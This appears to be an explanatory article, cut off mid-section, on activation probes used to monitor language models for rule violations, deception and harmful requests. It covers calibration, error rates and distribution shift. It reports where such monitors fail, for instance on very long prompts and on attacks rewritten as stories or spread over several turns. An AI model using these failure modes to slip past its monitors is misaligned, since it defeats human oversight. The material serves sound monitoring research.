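# Can activation readouts support claims about rule-following beyond the data they were calibrated on?

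## What is an activation readout, and what does calibrating it involve?

An activation readout, which most papers call a probe, is a small function that takes the numbers inside a language model as it processes a text and turns them into a score for some property of that text. The property may be dishonesty, a dangerous request or a breach of company policy. Readouts are usually used for monitoring, where a high score prompts a person or a slower system to review the case. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* that organisations also use compliance monitoring as a legal and audit control. In that setting the score has to support a stronger claim, because someone will cite it as evidence that conduct follows a written rule.

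### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic for the transformer, the standard architecture. In layer $l$, at token position $i$, an attention block gathers information from this position and the earlier ones and adds its result to the vector. A feed-forward block then transforms the sum and adds a result of its own:

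$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l, \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Each block adds to the vector, making it a running total that researchers call the residual stream. Its value at a given layer and token is the activation that most readouts use. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that the residual stream is a good place to look because the network's components have no other channel for passing information between layers and positions. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token.

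Even a short text produces many activations. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the small open model on which Sadhu and colleagues ran most of their tests, has 16 layers, each of which produces a vector of 2,048 numbers for every token. A text of 100 tokens therefore yields 1,700 vectors, counting the initial vector for each token.

Activation readouts are useful partly because a model's answer can leave out information that its activations carry. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) compared answers with readouts on 152 samples of Python code, testing for security, a property of the input. Five models, asked to judge whether the code was secure with a yes or a no, were right 49 to 52% of the time, about chance. Readouts on the same models' activations were right 72 to 77% of the time, though they were tested on code from the same source as their training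 examples. A model's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute for a readout either, because it does not always match the computation behind the answer. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) give this as a motive for their work in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*.

The other reason for using readouts is their low cost. The model computes its activations anyway, so a readout adds only a few multiplications. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of having a language model check each prompt. The paper's work on harmful cyber requests informed the readouts that Google deployed.

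This assumes that the activations encode the property simply enough for a small function to detect it. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes high-level concepts as directions in the space of activations. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) stresses that this is still a hypothesis, with much better support for its weak form (some concepts are linear) than for its strong form (all are). Detecting deliberate misconduct requires a further assumption, and *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) explicitly states that the misbehaving model must form coherent, detectable representations of what it is doing. Researchers still dispute whether models do this.

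### Building a readout

Calibration here means fitting a readout and setting its threshold on labelled examples. (Probability calibration is different. It means making predictions made with 70% confidence come true 70% of the time.) Calibration starts with texts, some that follow the rule and some that violate it. Pairs that differ in compliance and little else are best, because whatever the two texts share cancels out when they are compared.

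For a readout of deception, Bajwa and Poesio took 306 true statements, placed each one after an instruction to be honest and again after one to be deceptive, and cut off the last five words so that the sentence could still end either way. They used only the activations over the truncated statement, because the instruction contains the label. The instruction still influences those activations through attention, which makes the method work but also means that the readout may respond to the instruction to deceive rather than to deception. In *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, a 2025 paper on rule-breaking, Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues split each policy into its rules and had GPT-4o write prompts, each with one good and one bad response.

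The builder then runs each text through the model, saves the activations, and looks for a direction that separates the classes. The simplest choice is the difference of class means. With $\mu^+$ for the average activation of the violating texts and $\mu^-$ for that of the compliant ones,

$$d = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad s(x) = d \cdot x$$

The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Here, a high score means a violation is likely. Sadhu and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their high scores mean compliance.

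Suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands. Two compliant texts give (0, 1) and (2, 3), and two violating texts give (3, 2) and (5, 4). The class means are (1, 2) and (4, 3), so $d$ = (3, 1). The compliant texts score 3·0 + 1·1 = 1 and 3·2 + 1·3 = 9, and the violating ones score 11 and 19. The class means score 5 and 15, and a threshold halfway between them, at 10, sorts all four texts correctly.

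Logistic regression is the common alternative. It models the probability of a violation as

$$P(\text{violation} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

and an optimiser adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The difference of means depends on the two class centres and nothing else. Logistic regression takes account of every training activation and can find a better separation where the centres are a poor guide, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains. On the four toy texts, with a very light penalty, it settles close to the direction (1, −1). Both compliant texts then score −1 and both violating texts +1, with no spread inside either class, and the natural threshold is 0.

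A fifth text has activation (2, 5). The difference of means gives 3·2 + 1·5 = 11, which raises an alarm, while the direction (1, −1) gives 2 − 5 = −3, well on the compliant side. Both readouts classified every calibration example correctly, so those examples can't determine which readout is right about the fifth text.

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark describe this situation for true and false statements that vary along a feature unrelated to truth. They recommend the difference of means, which they found about as accurate as logistic regression and more closely tied to the model's later output.

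Rachmil and colleagues estimate the mean and covariance of compliant activations, rescale the space so that these activations vary equally in every direction, and score a new activation by its distance from the mean. The method doesn't use a separating direction, and it uses violating examples only to choose the layer and the threshold.

A text has many tokens and an alarm needs one number, so the builder must also decide how to pool. Many studies take the last token. It is the only position from which attention reaches the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes. Others average the token scores, or keep the highest. An average can bury a short passage: ten tokens that score 5 among 990 that score 0 come out at 0.05. Attention pooling learns the weights, with trained vectors $q$ and $v$:

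$$s = \sum_j a_j \,(v \cdot x_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{q \cdot x_k}}$$

Whether a readout works at all can depend on how it pools activations across tokens. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted readouts to distinguish test prompts from ordinary use, which is again a property of the input. In five of six models, readouts from the last token worked best in the middle-to-late layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, they were near chance in all but the first few layers, and the study added a version that averages over all tokens.

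The layer must also be chosen, normally by fitting a readout at every layer and keeping the one that best separates examples withheld from the fit. Sadhu and colleagues use 40% of their labelled pairs to fit the direction, 20% to choose the layer, 20% to set the threshold, and the remaining 20% only once, for the final test. Fitting the direction takes as few as ten pairs, but choosing the layer and setting the threshold require additional labels.

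### Thresholds and error rates

The table gives invented scores for ten cases, four of them violations.

| Case | Score | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | violation |
| B | 0.90 | violation |
| C | 0.80 | compliant |
| D | 0.70 | violation |
| E | 0.60 | compliant |
| F | 0.50 | compliant |
| G | 0.40 | violation |
| H | 0.30 | compliant |
| I | 0.20 | compliant |
| J | 0.10 | compliant |

With the threshold at 0.65, the readout flags A, B, C and D. One of the six compliant cases is among them, so the false positive rate is 17%. The readout misses one of the four violations (G), so the false negative rate is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 reduces the false positive rate to zero but doubles the false negative rate to 50%. Lowering it to 0.35 catches every violation but flags half of the compliant cases.

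AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random violation scores above a random compliant case, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The four violations and six compliant cases here form 24 pairs. A and B each score above all six compliant cases, D above five and G above three, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.0. Sadhu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.952 for their difference of means and 0.966 for a trained classifier that uses the same activations, both on new cases from the calibration distribution.

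AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same even when a threshold stops working. If we subtract 0.2 from every score in the table, the AUROC stays at 0.83, but the threshold of 0.65 now catches only A and B. Many studies therefore also report an error rate at a fixed operating point. Tyagi and Heimersheim, for example, report the share of positives caught when the false positive rate is 1%.

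The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is. Rachmil and colleagues maximise the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which would pick 0.65 in the table. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack 2. Those weights suit a service in which attacks are very rare. An auditor who worries more about missing a violation than about an unnecessary review would choose different weights and get different alarms from the same scores.

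### What the score is a score of

The procedure is the same whatever the labels stand for, and published readouts differ a good deal on this.

Some readouts detect a property of the input. Those of Kramár and colleagues flag prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, and one of Bajwa and Poesio's flags high-stakes conversations. Other readouts detect a property of the model's behaviour, such as a false statement. These include Bajwa and Poesio's deception and sycophancy readouts and Tyagi and Heimersheim's honesty readout. Tyagi and Heimersheim used questions that the model answers correctly when asked neutrally but falsely under pressure.

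A violation is a relation between behaviour and a rule. Sadhu and colleagues use the example of a firm that must delete personal data within ninety days but keeps it for four hundred. If the limit were five hundred days, the same conduct would comply. A function of the conduct alone gives the same verdict under both rules, so it is wrong under one of them.

Only a readout of this relation measures compliance. Readouts of the other two can indicate a violation where there is none, or miss one that occurred. A model that refuses a harmful request has broken no rule. A model playing a lying character in a story may have permission to say false things, and one that discloses a patient's records may violate a privacy rule even if every word is true.

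Sadhu and colleagues and Rachmil and colleagues both try to detect rule violations, but their results mostly concern violations described in text a model reads, rather than violations the model is committing. Sadhu and colleagues score written cases, each with a rule and a scenario. Rachmil and colleagues' main benchmark consists of finished dialogues. They couldn't access the models that originally produced these dialogues, so they ran the text through a second model and used its activations.

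### Leaving the calibration distribution

The calibration distribution is the population of inputs, rules and model versions that the labelled examples came from. A later case can fall outside it because it involves a different kind of input, a different rule, a different model version, or some combination of these.

- **New inputs.** The rule and the model stay the same, but the texts differ: long dialogues where calibration used single questions, or hospital records where it used bank files.
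- **New rules.** The ninety-day limit becomes five hundred days, or a different regulation applies. The text of the case may not change at all.
- **A changed model.** Further training alters the weights, and with them the activations that a given text produces. A direction fitted on the old version may no longer line up with anything useful.

How much this matters depends on the claim being made. "This transcript scores high" is a measurement that anyone with the model, the readout and the text can repeat, and it holds even if the readout is useless as a detector.

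To claim that "violations are rare in this population", such as last month's customer conversations, we need error rates that hold for that population. If a share $\pi$ of the conversations are violations, the expected share of alarms is $\pi(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$, where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. With the rates from the table at 0.65, if 20% of conversations trigger alarms, we estimate that just under 6% are violations. If the false positive rate that month was 20% instead of 17%, the estimate would be zero.

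"The model follows the rule" is a compliance claim, which covers a range of situations, including ones nobody has sampled. To support it, a readout's score must respond to violations of this rule specifically, not to wrongdoing in general. Supporting it also requires some reason to think that few alarms mean few violations, because a readout that misses the violations this model commits would also raise few alarms.

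## What does calibration guarantee, and when does the guarantee lapse?

A readout's error rates come from a test on labelled examples, and a compliance claim applies them to unlabelled cases. Calibration justifies that step only if the new cases are exchangeable with the test cases, meaning that shuffling the two sets together would not change their joint probability distribution. The measured false positive and false negative rates then apply to the new cases, within sampling error. Independent draws from a single population are exchangeable. Test cases from March and conversations from June may not be, because the users, the rule or the model may have changed.

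### Setting a threshold by rank

Exchangeability alone is enough to set a threshold with a known false positive rate, whatever the distribution of the scores. Suppose we have scores for 99 compliant cases that were not used to fit the readout, and we score a new compliant case. Barring ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. If the threshold is the 95th-lowest of the old scores, the new score exceeds it only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%.

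This is the central step of conformal prediction, a framework that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give the general form. For $n$ old scores and a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, the threshold $\tau$ is the $k$-th lowest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad P(s_{n+1} > \tau) \le \alpha$$

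and the brackets mean rounding up. If $k$ is larger than $n$, the threshold is infinite and the readout never raises an alarm, so a guaranteed false positive rate of 1% takes at least 99 compliant cases. The same reasoning at the bottom of the ranking, with violations in place of compliant cases, limits the miss rate.

Calibration guarantees a readout's reliability only on average over the population. A readout with a 5% false positive rate overall might wrongly flag 1% of short conversations and 40% of long ones. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that classifiers of images and human actions could look reliable on average while failing badly on individual classes. Calibrating each category separately gives each one its own guarantee but requires labels for every category. Calibration can't guarantee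 the verdict on a single input, because a method with guaranteed reliability at every input would have to produce prediction intervals of infinite expected length, according to proofs cited by Tibshirani and colleagues.

### Counting misses

Suppose an auditor fixes the threshold, collects 300 fresh violations, and finds that the readout catches all of them. If the true miss rate is $p$ and the violations are independent draws, the chance of seeing no misses is $(1-p)^{300}$. The exact 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

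$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

A readout with a miss rate above about 1% would have missed at least one violation in more than 95% of such tests. For no misses in $n$ cases, $3/n$ is a good approximation, so 100 violations give a bound of 3% and 3,000 give 0.1%. When there are $m$ misses, the bound is the $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{m} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

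Three misses among 300 give an observed miss rate of 1%, but the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the true rate is about 2.6%. Sadhu and colleagues apply this bound to their own results and never report a perfect score as 1.0.

Independence is a stronger requirement than exchangeability, and synthetic test sets can easily violate it. If a language model wrote the 300 violations from ten templates, and the readout catches either all or none of the violations from each template, the test has only ten independent draws. Zero misses in ten draws gives an upper bound of 26% on the miss rate. Sadhu and colleagues checked for a related weakness in their written compliance cases, 68% of which shared a source rule with a training case. When they kept only test cases whose rules were absent from training, the AUROC stayed at about 0.96.

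Bounds on several rules at once need more labels, because each additional bound is another chance to be wrong. Han and colleagues give a formula for the smallest usable sample per class when guarantees for $K$ classes must all hold together with probability $1-\delta$:

$$n \ge \frac{\log(\delta/2K)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

With 20 rules in place of the classes, a tolerated miss rate of 1% and 95% confidence, it comes to 666 violations per rule.

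### What alarms and silences are worth

Error rates describe how a readout behaves on cases we already know to be violations or not. A reviewer who sees an alarm has to judge how likely the case is to be a violation, and that also depends on how common violations are.

Take a readout that detects 80% of violations and flags 1% of compliant cases, in a service where one case in 1,000 is a violation. A million cases contain 1,000 violations, of which the readout flags 800. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 compliant cases. Only 800 of the 10,790 alarms are real, or about 7%. In symbols, with $\pi$ for the share of violations,

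$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi(1-\text{FNR})}{\pi(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

The remaining 989,210 conversations are not flagged, and 200 of them contain violations. The probability of a violation is therefore about 0.02% in an unflagged conversation, compared with 0.1% overall. A report that "99.98% of unflagged conversations were compliant" would be true, but 99.9% of all conversations, flagged or not, were compliant.

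Benchmarks tend to hide this effect. Sadhu and colleagues' main compliance benchmark has equal numbers of violating and compliant cases, so 99% of alarms would be real at the same error rates. If only one case in 1,000 were a violation, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.08% for even half of the alarms to be real. By the binomial bound, confirming a rate that low takes about 3,700 compliant cases with no false alarms.

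A single alarm that is right 7% of the time doesn't show that the model broke a rule, but it can still be useful for choosing what to review, since a flagged case is 74 times as likely to be a violation as a random one. Kramár and colleagues use readouts to detect harmful cyber prompts, and they send the cases with scores in an uncertain middle range, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The readout and the language model together made fewer errors than either did alone.

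### Three kinds of shift

All of these figures depend on new cases resembling the test cases. An input $x$ and its label $y$ (violating or compliant) have a joint distribution $P(x,y)$. Statisticians classify distribution shifts by which part of $P(x,y)$ changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes while the label for any given input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For example, a bank might calibrate a readout for its ninety-day deletion rule on short customer files and then apply the readout to long email threads. The shift doesn't change the correct verdict on any particular thread, but it can change the overall error rates, because the readout may do worse on threads than on files.

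Label shift is a change in how common violations are, $P(y)$, without a change in what violations or compliant cases look like, $P(x \mid y)$. Suppose a faulty deletion script raises the share of violations from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The false positive and false negative rates stay the same, but the share of alarms that flag real violations rises from 7% to 45%.

Concept shift changes the correct label for the same input, as when the retention limit moves from ninety days to five hundred.

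For activation readouts, the type of shift depends on what we count as the input $x$. If $x$ includes the text of the rule, replacing the rule is a covariate shift, and a readout that combines the rule with the facts could remain correct. If the readout's score ignores the rule, the same replacement is a concept shift.

A readout also works on activations rather than text. Suppose two kinds of text produce nearly the same activation, but one usually follows the rule and the other usually breaks it. If the second kind becomes more common, the share of violations at that activation rises, even though no text's label has changed. The covariate shift in the texts has caused a concept shift in the activations. Further training of the model can also cause a concept shift.

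Calibration can also become unreliable when the settings under which a model runs change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models on four datasets, varying quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, and temperature, which controls the randomness of its output. Even when the tasks stayed the same, these settings could change the distribution of scores enough that tests under matched settings substantially overstated reliability in use. The study measured sets of possible answers rather than compliance readouts. Of the two settings, only quantization can affect a readout applied to a fixed text, because temperature acts after the model has computed its activations.

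### A bound on error under shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on the error in a new distribution that holds for any kind of shift. Let $S$ be the calibration distribution (they call it the source), $T$ the new one (the target), and $h$ a readout with its threshold, chosen from a class $\mathcal H$ such as all linear readouts at one layer. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

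$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\,\hat d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(U_S,U_T) + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda$$

The left side is the quantity we want, the share of new cases that the readout misclassifies. The term $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the same share in the calibration distribution, which we can estimate with an ordinary test on held-out examples.

The next term measures the distance between the old and new inputs, with reference to the readouts we might use:

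$$d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H} = 2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\Big|P_S[h(x)\neq h'(x)] - P_T[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\Big|$$

This distance is the largest difference, across all pairs of readouts, between how often a pair disagrees on one distribution and how often it disagrees on the other. In the previous section's toy example, the directions (3, 1) and (1, −1) agreed on every calibration text and disagreed on the fifth. If texts like the fifth are common in the new distribution, the distance is large. Estimating it requires no compliance labels. A common approximation is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better the classifier does, the larger the estimated distance.

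The square root allows for sampling error in that estimate. It depends on the number $m'$ of unlabelled inputs from each distribution and on $d$, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of readouts is. A linear readout on the 2,048 numbers of a Llama-3.2-1B activation has $d = 2{,}049$. With a million inputs from each distribution, this term alone is about 0.98, so the bound permits almost any error rate. The bound is still useful because it identifies what the error depends on. Ben-David and colleagues used it that way in their experiments, which classified product reviews as positive or negative. For two of their sources, reviews of books and of DVDs, the distance from the target (clothing reviews) alone was well above one half. More distant sources still produced higher error, as the theory predicts.

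The last term, $\lambda$, is the combined error of the best single readout for both distributions:

$$\lambda = \min_{h\in\mathcal H}\,[\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)]$$

The part $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is a rate of disagreement with the correct labels in the new distribution, so computing it requires some of those labels. Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough labels to estimate $\lambda$ accurately wouldn't need to adapt an old classifier. They treated $\lambda$ as negligible for the reviews, reasonably assuming that words of praise and complaint mean much the same for every product.

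A change of rule can make that assumption fail completely. Suppose the retention limit moves from ninety to five hundred days, the case texts do not change, and 30% of the cases involve retention periods between the two limits. A readout that depends only on the text and was perfect under the old rule has $\varepsilon_S(h) = 0$. The distance between old and new inputs is also 0, but the readout's error rate under the new rule is 30%. All of that error comes from $\lambda$, because no verdict on a case in that 30% is correct under both rules.

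The bound is also less informative when violations are rare, because it covers total error. If one case in 1,000 is a violation, a readout that never raises an alarm misses every violation but has an error rate of only 0.1%.

### Reweighting old examples

Under covariate shift, old labels can still be informative if we count each example according to how common its kind has become. The weight is the ratio of the new density to the old, and the weighted average of the old errors gives the new error rate:

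$$w(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}, \qquad \varepsilon_T(h) = \mathbb{E}_S\big[w(x)\,\mathbf 1\{h(x)\neq y\}\big]$$

Suppose a readout flags 1% of short compliant conversations and 6% of long ones. Of 300 compliant calibration cases, 240 are short and 60 are long, so the expected false positive rate is 2%. In the new population, 20% of compliant cases are short and 80% are long. Weighting the short calibration cases by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and the long ones by 0.8/0.2 = 4 gives a corrected false positive rate of 5%.

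Precision suffers, because a few heavily weighted examples now determine most of the estimate. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size, which Tibshirani and colleagues quote, is

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

Here it gives 300²/975, or about 92. After reweighting, the 300 labelled cases are worth 92.

Weighted conformal prediction applies the same weights to the choice of threshold. Each old score counts in proportion to $w(x_i)$ instead of equally, and the new case contributes its own weight at a score of infinity. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* tests the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise with five input variables, a very different setting from language models. Prediction intervals with a 90% target contained the true value 90.2% of the time without shift and 82.2% of the time under an artificial shift in the mix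 of inputs. Weighting with the true ratios restored coverage to 90.8%, and weighting with ratios estimated by a classifier trained to separate old inputs from new gave 91.0%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats label shift in the same way, with weights that depend on how much more or less common each label has become.

Both forms of weighting for covariate shift need overlap, meaning that every kind of input in the new distribution must also be possible in the old one. If the calibration set had contained no long conversations, there would be no long examples to reweight. Having too few is also a problem. In the example above, a new long conversation carries 4/304, or 1.3%, of the total weight. If the tolerated false positive rate is 1%, the weighted threshold for that conversation is infinite, so the readout can't flag any long conversation. Sixty long examples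 are too few to guarantee a rate of 1%.

Overlap becomes less plausible as the number of variables grows. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that the more we record about each patient, the easier it is to predict whether they were treated. Strict overlap requires the density ratio between the two groups to stay within fixed limits, and *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) shows how demanding this is. For a single normally distributed variable, strict overlap holds only if both groups have the same distribution.

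Activations have thousands of entries. Suppose each of 2,048 entries is independent with standard deviation 1, and a change of topic raises every mean by 0.1. Each entry changes little, but a linear classifier that uses all of them can tell old activations from new ones 99% of the time. By the formula above, about a billion calibration examples would then be worth one or two fresh ones. Entries of real activations are correlated, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why weighting by the full activation is rarely practical.

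Tibshirani and colleagues describe a way to avoid this problem when the shift acts only through a simpler variable, such as conversation length. If the proportion of long conversations has changed but conversations of a given length are otherwise the same, weights based on length alone are correct. Using those weights requires defending the assumption that nothing else changed.

### Displaced thresholds and lost rankings

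A readout can fail on new cases because its threshold is in the wrong place or because it ranks cases less accurately. Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the mean is 0 for compliant cases and 3 for violations, and the threshold is 2.33. If a shift adds 1 to every score, the threshold is now too low, but the order of the cases is unchanged. If the violations' mean instead falls to 1, the two groups' scores overlap more and the ranking gets worse.

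| | AUROC | False positive rate | Violations detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration distribution | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 0.98 | 9% | 95% |
| Violations' mean falls to 1 | 0.76 | 1% | 9% |

Raising the threshold to 3.33 fully corrects for the displaced scores. No threshold restores the old performance after the loss of ranking. Lowering the threshold to 0.33 in that case brings detection back to 75%, but the readout then flags 37% of compliant cases.

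Both failures occur in practice. When Sadhu and colleagues moved readouts between regulatory domains, the average AUROC barely fell, from 0.952 to 0.943, but a threshold set for 5% false positives produced a false positive rate of 26–31% at the 95th percentile of domain pairs. When they moved readouts between regulatory cases and general safety data, AUROC dropped to about chance.

The loss of ranking is more dangerous than the displacement and harder to notice. With one violation per 1,000 cases, the readout in the table initially flags 1.1% of all cases. After the displacement it flags 9.3%, and someone will investigate. After the loss of ranking it flags 1.0%, so a team watching the alarm rate would see almost no change, even though the share of violations missed rose from a quarter to nine tenths.

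The false positive rate depends only on compliant cases, which are plentiful. If violations are known to be very rare, the threshold can even be set using unlabelled new cases, because nearly all of them are compliant and the 99th percentile of their scores is close to the threshold that flags 1% of compliant cases. Checking whether the readout still detects violations, however, requires examples of new violations.

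### New labels or a named assumption

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlabelled cases, however many, can't in general determine how accurate an arbitrary classifier is on new inputs. Even with complete knowledge of the calibration distribution and of the new inputs, that accuracy is undetermined unless some assumption about the shift fixes the inputs' labels. Different assumptions can fit the same data and imply different accuracies.

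Suppose we record only whether the readout flags each case. In calibration, 500 of 1,000 cases are violations, and the readout flags 400 of these and 100 of the compliant cases. In a new month without labels, it flags 320 of 1,000 cases. Under label shift, the false positive and miss rates both stay at 20%, so 320 flags imply 200 violations. Under covariate shift, 80% of flagged cases and 20% of unflagged cases are still violations, so the same 320 flags imply 392 violations.

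| | Calibration | New month, label shift | New month, covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 500 | 320 | 320 |
| Violations | 500 | 200 | 392 |
| Missed violations | 100 | 40 | 136 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% | 35% |

More unlabelled cases would give a more precise estimate of the 32% alarm rate but would not help decide between the two columns. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a geometric example of the same problem, in which either of two coordinates could be the one to rely on. No amount of labelled old data and unlabelled new data can show which, because the two candidates differ only in how they label the new inputs.

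Han and colleagues show that guaranteeing detection can waste effort when a new group of conversations has low scores. The conversations may all be compliant, or some may be violations, and every measurement made without labels would be the same in either case. A rule that guarantees detection when there are violations must therefore treat many of these conversations as possible violations, and that effort is wasted if they are all compliant.

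These results describe the worst case, and real shifts are often milder. Garg and colleagues propose a way to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new data. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old labelled cases above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those cases. The share of new cases above the same threshold is then the estimate. On standard benchmarks, mostly of images, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. The method works when the relation between confidence and correctness also holds on the new data, and Garg and colleagues say it must fail on some shifts. Only labels from the new data can show whether a given deployment has undergone such a shift.

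A compliance claim outside the calibration distribution needs either labels from the new distribution or an assumption specific enough to challenge. Examples of such assumptions are "only the proportion of long conversations has changed" and "violations have become more common but look the same". "The readout generalises" is too vague to check.

New labels take a lot of work to collect when violations are rare. Bounding the miss rate at 1% takes about 300 violations, and if one case in 1,000 is a violation, a random sample would need about 300,000 cases to include that many. Reviewing only the cases the readout flags would take far less work, but it would never find a violation the readout had missed.

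## How well have readouts carried over to unfamiliar inputs?

In published tests, some readouts rank unfamiliar cases almost as well as the ones they were calibrated on, while others miss nearly everything they should detect or rank cases in reverse. In all the tests below, the researchers had labels for the new inputs, so they could measure errors directly instead of relying on an assumption about how the inputs had shifted. These readouts are meant to detect harmful requests, deceptive answers, injected instructions, and mistakes in recalling something from the prompt, not violations of a stated rule.

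### Harmful requests in very long prompts

The broadest tests come from Google DeepMind's January 2026 study of readouts for Gemini. Kramár and colleagues tested readouts that detect harmful cyber requests, a property of the input, from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They fitted nearly all of these readouts on short prompts, because including prompts of up to a million tokens made training 22 times as expensive. They then built long test prompts by adding code from public repositories to a request, which they placed at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

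A linear readout that averages over all tokens missed 13.7% of the short attacks and 99.1% of the long ones. With attention pooling, the miss rate was 10.0% for short attacks and 87.9% for long ones.

Dilution explains most of this. In an average, a request of 100 tokens has a tenth of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but a nine-thousandth in a prompt of 900,000. Attention pooling can favour the request, but the weights must add up to one. Suppose each token of the request gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. The request's 100 tokens then receive 99% of the total weight among 900 ordinary tokens, but 10% among 900,000. In Kramár and colleagues' results for long inputs, the attention readout missed most of the attacks and flagged none of the harmless prompts, although they write that it raises too many alarms on such inputs.

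The redesigned readout computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as its score, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute it. After training only on short prompts, the readout missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

Taking a maximum has the opposite weakness, because every extra window is another chance for a false alarm. If each window of a harmless prompt independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, the readout would flag 0.1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 windows and 59% of those with 900,000. One design that kept the highest-scoring single tokens flagged every long attack, but also 44% of the harmless long prompts.

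| Readout | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention pooling | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention pooling, long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
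| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Highest single tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 44.0% |

No readout design was best on every kind of unfamiliar input. The moving-average readout appears to do well at detecting multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts innocently and becomes malicious, but it also flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Complete language models struggled with these inputs too. When Kramár and colleagues asked them to classify the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of the long attacks and 21% of the attacks rewritten as stories, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of the long attacks.

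### Malicious prompts from other datasets

Changing the source of the prompts can reduce a readout's accuracy as much as changing their length. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested readouts of whether a prompt is malicious, again a property of the input, on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They fitted a classifier to the last token's activation in the last layer, using harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and malicious questions from one of two other datasets. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same sources was above 98% for every model.

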